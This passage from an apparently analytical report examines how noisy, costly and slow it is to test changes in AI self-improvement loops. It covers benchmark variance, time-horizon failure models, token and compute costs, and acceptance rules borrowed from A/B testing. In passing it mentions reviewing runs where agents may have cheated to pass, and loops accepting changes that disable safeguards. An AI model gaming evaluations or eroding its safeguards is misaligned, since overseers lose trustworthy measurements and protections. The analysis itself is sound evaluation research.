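Researchers recognised this problem before language-model agents existed. Jarmak recounts a 2018 experiment in which Reimers and Gurevych compared identical systems using one score from each. Up to 26% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. In 2020 Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 2,100 times with the same settings and found that changing only the random seed substantially changed the results. Madaan, Singh and colleagues extended this kind of measurement to modern language-model benchmarks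 in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), using variation between seeds to measure noise. Wang objects that this measure leaves out task-sampling variance, because all the models answer the same questions.

Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with further training, can still be very noisy. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes before repeating one with new seeds. The three scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had written down.

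Much of the drop in the bad run came with a failure to follow instructions. That model left out the requested final answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Using the standard deviation of 4.4 points, the researchers calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, at 90% power would take about 11 training runs per recipe, and that an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Both were beyond their budget. With only three runs, the standard deviation is itself uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points.

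Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, has given steadier results in some experiments. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three seeds, and its average over a set of benchmarks ranged from 54.0 to 54.5. The paper was testing a short warm-up on an artificial language of nested brackets, which raised scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points over ordinary runs with the same seeds. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), three versions of the last tenth of a training run gave average scores with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. This probably understates the noise between runs trained from scratch, because the three versions shared the first nine tenths of their training.

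*Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with eight seeds and found that benchmark accuracy varied greatly, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of smaller models and found that most behaved very consistently, with a few outliers.

Averaging over many benchmarks explains some of the disagreement. In the metadata experiment, individual benchmarks had standard deviations of up to 0.9 points, while their average varied little. The amount of noise greatly affects how many training runs a self-improvement loop needs. One run per method is about enough to detect a 1-point gain when the standard deviation is 0.25 points, as in the three bracket-free pretraining runs, but it would take about 300 runs per method at 4.4 points, as in the Greek experiment.

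Measuring where the largest models fall between these extremes is difficult because it requires repeating their training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) consider that too expensive, so in *Signal and Noise* they measure how much a model's score fluctuates over the last few saved versions of a single training run. This costs far less, but it could easily miss a run that went wrong early and then settled at a low score.

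### Noise compared with typical gains

Bjarnason and colleagues and Jarmak both treat gains of 2 to 3 points as common claims for new agents, although neither surveyed the literature. At the median noise level on SWE-bench Verified, a change that does nothing will appear to gain at least 2 points about 17% of the time if each agent makes one pass. If a self-improvement loop tries ten such changes with one pass each, the highest-scoring one will on average score about 2.3 points above its true level, so the loop could report an ordinary-looking gain without having improved.

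Some developers already repeat their tests. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models, gives averages over four passes because scores from a single pass can vary widely. At the median noise level, four passes per agent are enough to reliably detect a gain of about 3 points, so they can detect the larger of the gains typically claimed but not the smaller ones.

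Large changes in performance are easy to detect. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 scored up to 15 points higher in one harness than in another, and Claude Haiku 4.5's scores differed by 22 points between two harnesses. A self-improvement loop that starts with a poor harness could find its first improvements with very little testing.

These figures may not apply well to the strongest current agents. Most of the repeated-run measurements come from coding, and the best agent in the SWE-bench study solved 64% of the tasks, far fewer than leading models solve now. Leading models may be less noisy, since an agent that passes 90% of 500 tasks cannot have a run-to-run standard deviation above about 1.3 points. But the harnesses in that study kept the full history of each run, while many commercial agents summarise the history as they work, which could add noise.

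Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to be noisier because an early difference between runs has more steps in which to grow. Pass-or-fail scoring limits this noise. Even if every task had a 50% chance of passing, which is the noisiest case, the standard deviation on 500 tasks would be 2.2 points, and detecting a 1-point gain would take about 78 passes per agent instead of 36. Longer tasks can therefore raise the number of passes needed to only slightly more than double, but the cost of each pass has no such limit.

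## What happens to the cost of testing as tasks get longer?

Longer tasks could make testing more expensive because each run uses more computing power, each result takes longer to arrive, suitable tasks are harder to find, and the results may be noisier.

The evidence that longer tasks give noisier results is weak. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. This is at most 1/4 however long the task is, so a longer task is noisier than a shorter one only if its pass rate is closer to 50%.

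Bjarnason and colleagues predict that longer tasks will be noisier, but the few available measurements don't clearly support this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on every run, failed about a third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. On SWE-bench Verified, where most tasks are shorter, DeepSWE-preview had mixed results on 37% of tasks. The comparison is rough because the models are different, but it gives no sign that longer tasks make an agent more erratic.

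### A constant rate of failure

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, and Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers a simple model of why. In this model, an agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in each minute of a task, however far it has already got. Task length is measured by how long a person would take, so a task that takes a person an hour counts as 60 minutes even if the agent finishes it in ten.

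The pass rate then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays, and the time horizon is the half-life. An agent with a 16-hour horizon passes 71% of 8-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 25% of 32-hour tasks. For a task of length t and a horizon of H:

pass rate = 2^(−t/H)

Ord's model would be exactly right if every task were a chain of small steps, each with an independent chance of going wrong, and the agent could never recover from a mistake. Ord compared it with METR's early results on 170 tasks. The model predicts that the length at which an agent passes 80% of tasks is about a third of its 50% time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured about a quarter (15 minutes against 59), but the difference was within the margin of error. Ord's curve fitted the data about as well as METR's, which has one more adjustable number.

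In this model, the failure rate, the chance of a fatal error per unit of task length, is 0.69/H (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). An agent with a 16-hour horizon therefore makes an average of one fatal error per 23 hours of tasks.

From here it is possible to work out what a test costs. What follows is again an original calculation, not a published result. For a system close to a perfect score, detecting a 10% cut in failures took roughly 1,500 observed failures, and much the same count applies here. Suppose that, over the same amount of work, the incumbent fails F times and the candidate 0.9F times on average. When failures are rare and independent, the variance of their number equals the average number, so the standard error of the difference is about √(2F). The difference again has to be 2.8 standard errors:

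0.1F = 2.8 × √(2F), so F = 2 × 2.8² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

The power of the test depends on how many failures it observes. An agent that fails once every 23 task-hours (hours of work, measured by how long a person would need) produces 1,570 failures in about 36,000 task-hours. That is 18 years of full-time human work for each of the two systems. The requirement rises in proportion to the time horizon, because a better agent takes longer to fail:

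| Time horizon | Average task time between failures | Task-hours per system to detect a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 6 minutes | 150 |
| 1.5 hours | 2.2 hours | 3,400 |
| 16 hours | 23 hours | 36,000 |
| 40 hours | 58 hours | 90,000 |

The top row roughly matches Claude Opus 3, from March 2024, and the bottom row roughly matches the best models now. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If the model behind the table holds, confirming the same proportional improvement now takes about 600 times as many task-hours as it did in early 2024.

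A loop can't escape this by testing on shorter tasks. The next table shows what it takes to detect the same 10% cut, for an agent with a 16-hour horizon, on tasks of different lengths:

| Task length | Pass rate | Gain (points) | Runs per system | Incumbent's failures | Task-hours per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 92% | 0.8 | 18,700 | 1,560 | 37,500 |
| 8 hours | 71% | 2.5 | 5,200 | 1,530 | 42,000 |
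| 16 hours | 50% | 3.6 | 3,040 | 1,520 | 49,000 |
| 64 hours | 6% | 2.0 | 2,300 | 2,160 | 147,000 |

Short tasks take little time to run, but the agent hardly ever fails them, so the test requires a great many runs. The number of failures required stays close to 1,570 until the tasks become much too hard, when almost every run fails and one more failure adds little information. Even before that point, testing with longer tasks takes somewhat more hours of work in total, because a run of a 16-hour task that goes wrong in its second hour still counts as 16 hours.

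If the loop always tests at its own horizon, where the pass rate is 50%, it needs about 3,040 runs per system. Each time the horizon doubles, the number of runs stays the same but each run takes twice as long.

The amount of testing needed still depends more on the size of each improvement than on anything else. Doubling a time horizon takes six or seven successive 10% cuts in the failure rate. Going from 16 hours to 32 this way, and confirming each cut separately, would take roughly 330,000 task-hours per system. A single change that halved the failure rate could be detected after about 50 failures, or 1,100 task-hours.

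### Where the model goes wrong

Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) accepts a reanalysis of METR's data that let the rate change during a task. For every AI model in the reanalysis, the rate fell as the task went on. Ord had noted a hint of this in the human results in the original paper. People passed half of the tasks that were about 1.5 hours long. At a constant failure rate, they would have passed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they passed more than 20%.

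The reanalysis adds one number, k, to the formula, which becomes 2^(−(t/H)^k). A constant failure rate means k = 1, and a falling rate means k is below 1. The estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6 and have changed little as models have improved, while the estimate for people is about 0.37. With k = 0.6, an agent with a 16-hour horizon passes more 32-hour tasks (35%) but fewer 2-hour tasks (82%) than a constant rate implies.

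The required number of failures stays the same, because the calculation above didn't depend on the rate being constant. If an improvement removes a tenth of the agent's risk at every task length, we still have to observe about 1,570 failures. But short tasks now produce more failures per hour, so testing on 2-hour tasks would take about 17,000 task-hours instead of 37,500. The number of task-hours needed at that length would also grow more slowly than the time horizon.

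Whether the loop can use that saving depends on what it has changed. A better way of tracking a long history, or of recovering from a mistake made ten hours earlier, might have no effect on 2-hour tasks.

The rate can fall even if an agent doesn't get safer as it works through a task. Ord pointed out in his original paper that some tasks are probably easier than others per hour of work. If each task had its own constant rate, the average over a mixed collection would still appear to decline. METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation, since a third of the tasks were certain passes and a third were certain failures.

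If that pattern is typical, a paired comparison helps a lot, because tasks that always pass or always fail come out the same for both systems and add no noise. Suppose the chances of success on the mixed third are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the change helps only on those tasks. Detecting the 10% cut would then take about 700 runs of 16-hour tasks per system, down from 3,040. This is close to a best case, because a change that turned some sure passes into failures and some sure failures into passes would add noise.

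The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an AI system. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, a longer task therefore costs more to run but produces hardly any more failures.

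The number of task-hours a test needs also depends on the kind of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from METR's tasks with data on AI performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as 16 minutes and 9 minutes. If the failure rate is constant, an agent with OpenAI's 16-minute horizon fails about once every 72 minutes of work, so collecting 1,570 failures takes only about 1,900 task-hours. Messy real work may therefore need fewer task-hours of testing than tidy benchmark tasks, provided the results can be judged reliably. Some of those failures may also be on tasks that nobody could have done, and these would give a self-improvement loop no useful information.

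The uncertainty is greatest for very reliable systems. Ord compares the falling-rate curve with METR's own curve, which fits the data slightly better. The task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is one-twentieth as long on the falling-rate curve as on METR's, and we can't tell from the data which curve is right.

### How much one result can tell

A run that lasts hours yields very little information if it is only marked pass or fail. Ord makes this point about training in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and learns from its marks. A mark with two possible outcomes carries at most one bit of information, and only if both outcomes are equally likely. For a system that passes 90% of the time, the average is about half a bit.

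METR allowed the model o3 about 16 million tokens per task, counting everything it read and wrote. Ord guesses that about a million of those were output, so each run gave less than one bit of information per million tokens written. Ord estimates that a model in ordinary pretraining can learn about three bits from each token.

The same one-bit ceiling applies to a self-improvement loop that tests its changes, but most of that bit reflects luck. If a loop is testing whether a candidate passes 53.6% of the time or only 50%, as in the 16-hour row of the table, one run provides about 0.004 bits of evidence on average.

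Ord suggests partial credit as a way round the problem, since a mark on a fine scale can in principle carry more than one bit, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Finer scores may not help much with testing. The flight-delay experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used them, and distinguishing two harnesses still took dozens of runs. The information argument also leaves out the rest of the run, though a person or an AI system that reads the transcript might see exactly why the agent failed.

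### Too few long tasks

METR's experience shows how quickly an evaluator can run out of long tasks. To estimate a time horizon, METR collects tasks of many lengths, pays skilled people to do most of them, and has the AI agent attempt each one several times. It then fits a curve of the agent's pass rate against the time each task takes a person, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This works only if the collection includes tasks the agent usually fails.

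In January, METR (2026) expanded the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which made its estimates noticeably tighter. A few months later, the collection could no longer give a precise estimate for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's estimate was 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

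At this point, a single task can change the estimate substantially. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have changed that estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

An analysis by METR found further problems with the time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6. Correcting a modelling mistake lowered the estimate to 12 hours. Leaving out the few tasks with public instructions lowered it to about 7, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. The analysis also considered a hypothetical version of Opus 4.6 that never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This version was strictly better than the real one, but its estimated horizon was 9 hours instead of 12. The fitted curve has to pass near the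 easy tasks as well as the hard ones, so removing a few careless mistakes on easy tasks makes it steeper, and it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. A loop that kept whichever version had the longer estimated horizon could therefore reject a real improvement.

The human times are uncertain as well. In METR's analysis, 80% of individual human attempts were within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. This widened the confidence intervals for individual models by 14%, and a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore much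 better evidence that agents are improving quickly than that one agent is better than another.

A self-improvement loop only has to test whether the candidate beats the incumbent on the same tasks. It can skip METR's measurements of how long the tasks take people, which saves a lot of money. Lee points out that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so a single human attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more.

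The loop still needs many different tasks, and repeating a few of them thousands of times is a poor substitute. Suppose it has only the five tasks of 16 hours or more, and the incumbent and candidate are as alike as the two coding models that Wang compared on SWE-bench Verified. Miller's formula, with the run-to-run variance from Miller's example, implies that even with unlimited runs the loop could not reliably detect a gain of less than about 12 points on other tasks of the same kind. If the two systems had different strengths, as in Miller's worked comparison, the limit would be about 36 points. The formula is only a rough guide with five tasks. To detect the 3.6-point gain from a 10% cut in failures, the loop would need at least 56 different tasks if the systems were alike and about 500 if they had different strengths, however many times it ran them.

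Measuring high reliability takes even more tasks. METR estimates that finding an agent's 99% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time, would take about 300 very varied tasks in each band of task lengths. An agent that reliable would fail about three of them. The marking would also have to be almost perfect, because if 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98% and every agent's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

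*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer collection of much longer tasks. According to Faisal, the best models' horizons on it are still doubling about every 3.6 months, though most of the human completion times are estimates. The collection also includes a few tasks that call for judgement. In one, AI systems designed evaluations for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. A self-improving AI would need to be good at this kind of work, and the self-improvement loop can't test it with a program that checks the answer.

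### What a run costs

Long runs can cost far more than short ones. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects published prices for many benchmarks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents on coding, web browsing, science and customer service, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 a run. MLE-bench gives an agent 24 hours and a graphics processor for each of 75 machine-learning competitions. One pass with OpenAI's o1-preview cost about $5,500, or $73 a run. PaperBench asks an agent to reproduce 20 research papers from scratch. One pass cost about $9,500, or $475 a paper, including $66 a paper for another model to grade the result.

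These benchmarks differ in much more than length, and the choice of model and harness can affect cost just as much. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent that scored 40% cost $1,577 and another that scored 42% cost $171. The models are also old, and the price of a given level of performance tends to fall. So the figures are useful mainly for showing how cost changes when a test has to detect a small difference.

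Take a gain of 2 points on MLE-bench, at a pass rate of 50%, with both systems on the same tasks and 25% disagreement. The earlier formula asks for 4,900 runs per system, which is about 65 passes:

| Test on MLE-bench | Passes per system | Cost for both systems |
|---|---|---|
| One pass each | 1 | $11,000 |
| Eight passes each (detects about 6 points) | 8 | $88,000 |
| Enough to detect 2 points | 65 | $720,000 |
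| Enough to detect 1 point | 261 | $2.9 million |

At the leaderboard's average price per run, the 2-point test would cost about $18,000. Hugging Face describes eight repeats as statistically credible and estimates that they would cost about $320,000 for the whole leaderboard and more than $75,000 for one agent on PaperBench. On a benchmark of this size, eight repeats are much better than one but still too few to detect most of the gains that developers report. Researchers have found ways to shrink benchmarks, but these methods save much less on agent tasks than on simple questions.

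Hugging Face puts the cost of training a leading language model at $50 million to $100 million. Compared with that, spending $2.9 million to confirm one change is affordable if the change is important, but hard to justify for each of a hundred minor changes.

### Cutting runs short

Limiting how many tokens an agent may use saves money on long tasks, but it can hide what the agent is able to do. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports experiments in which the same models attempted the same tasks under different token limits. In AISI's collection of small hacking tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens. No model completed a longer exercise, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

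Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks, measured at 80% success, from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the higher limit than older ones, so a low limit also made progress look slower than it was. Extra tokens helped most where an agent could check its own work, for instance by running code, and made little difference on a set of health questions.

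A tight token limit saves money but can lead a self-improvement loop to the wrong decision. Suppose the candidate checks its work more carefully than the incumbent, so it uses twice as many tokens and wins under a generous limit because it solves more of the long tasks. Under a tight limit, it would run out of tokens first and lose, and extra runs would only increase the statistical confidence in the wrong result.

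AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly as the time the task takes a person, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. Doubling the length of a task therefore raises the tokens needed by between 62% and 100%. If so, confirming a 10% cut in failures now takes between about 90 and 600 times as many tokens as it did when horizons were four minutes, ignoring any change in how efficiently models use tokens. The uncertainty is larger than that range suggests, because AISI also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. By those figures, tokens grow considerably faster than human time, which is inconsistent with a power of 1 or less.

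### Total compute and waiting time

Doing a test's runs in parallel shortens the wait for a result but doesn't reduce the computing power used or its cost. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. If an agent works four times as fast, a 16-hour task takes it 4 hours, and the 3,040 runs needed to detect a 10% cut in failures take about 12,200 hours of agent time per system. Those runs would take nearly a year and a half one after another, or 4 hours if the developer had enough computers to do them all at once.

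So the 36,000 task-hours mainly affect how much computing the tests need, and have little bearing on how long testing delays the loop. The delay is still at least as long as one run, and runs get longer as tasks do. If each change builds on the last, the six or seven cuts that double a 16-hour horizon need at least a day or so of testing in sequence. With month-long tasks of 160 hours, the same sequence would take more than ten days at the same working speed. Faster agents would shorten this, as would testing on shorter tasks when failures on those are a good predictor of failures on long ones.

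Some tasks involve waiting that a faster agent can't remove. On The Well, a benchmark for neural networks that simulate physical systems, evaluating one new design takes 80 separate training runs of 12 hours each, according to Hugging Face. A developer with 80 processors could finish them all in 12 hours, but adding more processors would reduce that time only if each run could itself be split up. RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, gives agents up to 8 hours on as many as six processors, and much of that time can go to training models. AI research is full of tasks like these, so developers running a self-improvement loop would most want to test on them.

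In practice, much of the delay in testing comes from causes other than the length of the runs. METR launches six runs of every task for each new model, about 1,000 in total. These should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks turn out to need repairs, and people have to review runs in which the agent may have cheated to pass. A developer that tested constantly could automate much of this. Tests of judgement, such as whether an AI system has chosen a promising research direction, would be harder to speed up because it may take months of further work to find out whether the choice was good.

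## Must a change be shown to help before it is kept?

The sample sizes so far assume that a loop confirms each improvement before keeping it. But the goal is a system that is much better after hundreds of changes, and some of those changes can be mistakes. Keeping a change that does nothing leaves the system no worse. A strict significance test prevents that nearly harmless mistake, but it also rejects many small improvements.

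A loop could instead keep any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent, even on a test far too small to confirm that the candidate is better. Many of its decisions would be wrong, but it would still improve on average if helpful candidates were a little more likely than harmful ones to outscore the incumbent.

### The average gain per candidate

To work out how fast such a loop improves, suppose that candidates' true effects follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, so half help and half do harm. Each candidate's measured lead is its true effect plus a random error with standard deviation s.

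The measured leads have variance τ² + s². Only a fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) of that variance comes from true effects, so the best estimate of a candidate's true effect is that fraction of its measured lead. If the loop keeps every candidate with a positive lead, the leads it keeps average √(τ² + s²)/√(2π) per candidate tested, a standard property of the normal distribution. Multiplying the two gives the true gain:

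gain per candidate = τ² / √(2π(τ² + s²))

*The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) derives a closed-form value for business experiments under the same assumption of normal effects. The application to self-improvement loops and the worked figures below are original to this report.

If τ is 1 point and both systems attempt the same 100 tasks and disagree on 10% of them, the error has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so a single result is weak evidence of whether a change helps. The loop still gains about 0.12 points per candidate on average, or one point for every 830 runs per system. Confirming a single 1-point gain takes about 7,800 runs per system.

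Even that comparison is too kind to confirmation, because the 7,800 runs only confirm an improvement that the loop has already found. A loop that confirms its changes also has to test all the candidates that don't help:

| Acceptance rule | Runs per system per candidate | Average gain per candidate (points) | Runs per system per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant at 5%, with 80% power for a 1-point gain | 7,840 | 0.30 | 26,000 |
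| Significant at 5%, small test | 100 | 0.02 | 4,800 |
| Any higher score, small test | 100 | 0.12 | 830 |

Most of the saving comes from using small tests, and the rest from no longer requiring statistical significance. On the small test, requiring significance loses about five sixths of the available gain.

About 40% of the changes this loop keeps are harmful. The system still improves because the helpful changes it keeps outnumber the harmful ones and have larger effects on average.

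After 50 candidates the average gain is 6 points, but about one loop in nine will be worse than when it started. The loop's own test scores won't show this, because the measured leads of the changes it keeps add up to 11 times the true gain.

The calculation also assumes new tasks for each candidate. A loop that reuses the same 100 tasks will gradually pick up changes that suit only those tasks. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) give a theoretical version of this warning in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. They propose requiring a candidate to win by a margin and limiting how complex the system may become.

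### What happens as improvements shrink

When s is much larger than τ, the gain per candidate is almost exactly proportional to τ². If typical effects are half as large, a loop with tests of a fixed size improves about a quarter as fast. A loop that confirms each step with adequate power improves only an eighth as fast, because it follows the cube rule from the earlier calculation of many small steps.

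The table shows the runs per system needed to gain one point, with 10% disagreement throughout:

| Typical effect τ (points) | Confirming each change | Keeping any higher score on 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26,000 | 830 |
| 0.5 | 210,000 | 3,200 |
| 0.1 | 26 million | 79,000 |

The looser rule requires far less evaluation in every row, and its advantage grows as improvements get smaller. But when effects are ten times smaller, it still requires about 95 times as much evaluation. Evaluation therefore still slows self-improvement under the looser rule, though by less.

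The loop also needs many more candidates. At τ = 0.1, it must generate about 790 to gain one point, and it keeps about 400 of them.

### The same question in business

Technology companies have faced this choice for years in A/B tests, where they randomly show some customers the existing version of a product and others a changed version. Many companies adopt the change only if the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a lead at least as large as the one observed, is below 0.05.

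In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) examined the rule of adopting a change only if its p-value is below 0.05, using data from three groups of Netflix experiments. True effects were centred close to zero. If the aim is the largest total improvement and changes cost nothing to adopt, a company should adopt every change with a positive expected effect. When the mean true effect is exactly zero, that means adopting every change with a positive measured effect, which is equivalent to a p-value threshold of 0.5. For one Netflix programme, the best threshold was closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. In a simulation based on similar data, the 0.05 rule lost up to nearly 80% of the possible gain.

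Sudijono and colleagues also considered a company that knows nothing about the likely effects of its ideas. Such a company minimizes its worst-case expected shortfall by adopting every change with a positive result.

Studies at other companies reached similar conclusions. Tripuraneni, Madeka and colleagues (2021) found the 0.05 rule far from optimal for Amazon's supply chain. *Test & Roll* (2018) calculated the most profitable test sizes for website designs, display advertisements and catalogues, and all were substantially smaller than those a standard hypothesis test would use. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017), which used eBay data, also found that 0.05 may be too strict in some settings. It added that the strict threshold may offer rough protection against people who retest variants of a failed idea until one passes, as an automated loop could easily do.

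The best test size also depends on how often an idea turns out to be exceptionally good. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) point out in *A/B Testing* that small tests can detect rare, very large successes. If most progress in AI comes from a few such ideas, a loop should test many ideas briefly, and small improvements matter less to its speed than the calculations above suggest.

### When the average proposal does harm

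The result changes sharply if the average proposal makes the system worse. Let μ (mu) be the average true effect, and let v = √(τ² + s²). Keeping any higher score now gives:

gain per candidate = μΦ(μ/v) + (τ²/v)φ(μ/v)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density. Suppose the average proposal lowers the score by 1 point and everything else in the 100-task example stays the same. The loop then loses about 0.27 points per candidate, although it appears to gain 0.88 based on its measured leads. The loop breaks even when the average proposal lowers the score by about a quarter of a point.

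A stricter rule prevents the loss. In this example, a candidate's expected effect is positive only if it leads by more than 10 points, or 3.2 standard errors. That is much stricter than the 5% level, and the loop would barely improve because so few candidates would pass. The loop would do better with larger tests. With about 1,000 tasks per candidate, it could keep any candidate that led by more than 1 point, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.16. Gaining a point would then take about 40,000 runs per system, nearly 50 times as many as when the average proposal was harmless.

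The cube rule also applies when the average proposal does harm. If effects and the average loss shrink in proportion, the loop needs more precise tests to pick out the good candidates. Halving both raises the best test size to about 4,000 tasks and the number of runs needed to gain a point to about 320,000 per system, eight times as many as before. The milder τ² rule therefore holds only while the average proposal does little or no harm.

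It isn't clear which case applies to AI research. Sudijono and colleagues think an average effect of zero or below is realistic for mature products, where people have already found most of the easy improvements. The average effect in a self-improvement loop may also fall toward zero or below as the loop uses up its easy gains. A proposer with better judgement would raise the average, so the amount of testing the loop needs depends partly on the quality of the ideas.

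A loop could estimate the average effect of its candidate changes from its own past tests, but small tests make this slow. With 100 tasks per candidate, it would need about 90 candidates to reliably detect an average loss of 1 point, and about 1,300 to detect a loss of a quarter of a point, the level at which the simple rule stops helping. The estimate should include all candidates, not only those the loop kept, because the kept ones include the luckiest scores. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) recommends judging a decision rule by its total return across many past experiments, with a correction for this bias.

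### Expensive proposals

The fewer resources it takes to make a candidate, the less each one should be tested. If making candidates took no resources and they were harmless on average, the best plan would be to try each on a single task and keep the few that won. Real candidates do take resources to make, and a loop that rejects a good one has to use more to replace it.

Suppose that making a candidate costs as much as 100 paired runs (one run by each system). If τ = 1 point and the two systems disagree on 10% of tasks, the best test has about 85 tasks. As long as the noise in the measured difference is larger than τ, a loop should spend roughly as much on testing a candidate as on making it. If a candidate costs as much as 10,000 paired runs, perhaps because it requires training, the best test has about 2,000 tasks, and more tasks would add little. In both cases, the loop should keep any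 candidate that scores higher, because the cost of making it is already spent.

If keeping a change has a drawback that rejecting it would not, the loop should require a larger measured lead. In the 100-task example, the best estimate of a true effect is one eleventh of the measured lead. If each kept change has a lasting drawback equivalent to 0.1 points, for instance because it makes every prompt longer, a candidate should lead by at least 1.1 points. Sudijono and colleagues calculated that the 0.05 rule would be right for the Netflix programme they examined if adopting a change took roughly a year's work by several engineers, which they consider realistic for some ideas but not for others. They also warn that many small changes make a product more complicated, a drawback that companies find hard to measure. A system with 400 tiny edits in its harness could have the same problem.

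### Changes that are hard to undo

A loop that maximises its average gain treats a loss of 1 point as no worse than missing a gain of 1 point. That makes sense if the loop can go back to an earlier version. After 50 candidates, it could compare the current version with the one it started from, and restore the old version if the new one turned out worse. Confirming a 6-point gain takes only about 200 to 540 runs per system, depending on how often the two versions' results differ.

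Reverting a change doesn't recover everything. Wu and colleagues point out that the loop has already used its resources, and that each accepted change influences what the system proposes and learns next. Sudijono and colleagues found almost no research on how much a false success slows later innovation. As a compromise, they suggest that a company adopt changes freely but build new ideas only on results with stronger evidence.

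Some losses should also count for more than gains. For the Netflix programme, losses would have to count about 60 times as much as gains to justify the 0.05 rule. That weighting is extreme for a website but could be reasonable for a change that might disable an AI system's safeguards. But a benchmark of ordinary tasks may not measure that harm, in which case a stricter threshold on it would provide little protection.

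Loops run on real agents support both sides. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) treats accepted edits as permanent. In all 20 settings tested, its stricter rule did better than keeping any edit that raised the score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) also favours a strict test in most cases, but calls it the wrong tool when real gains are tiny and missing one does more harm than wrongly keeping a bad change.

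### Statistical Gödel Machines

Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machines are a strict alternative, meant to accept only changes that are real improvements. The system can search for candidates by any method, but before adopting one, it must freeze the candidate, the version it would replace and the test rules, and then collect new evidence.

The evidence must be strong enough to issue what Wu and colleagues call a certificate. One way to test this is with a series of bets. The test starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets a fixed fraction of it on the candidate in each paired trial. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. A test at the 5% level therefore accepts the candidate once the money reaches 20 units. A stricter test requires a larger sum.

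A loop that used the 5% level every time would eventually accept something useless. Wu and colleagues therefore set an error budget for the whole life of the loop. In one version, test number k uses the significance level:

α = 0.05 / (k(k + 1))

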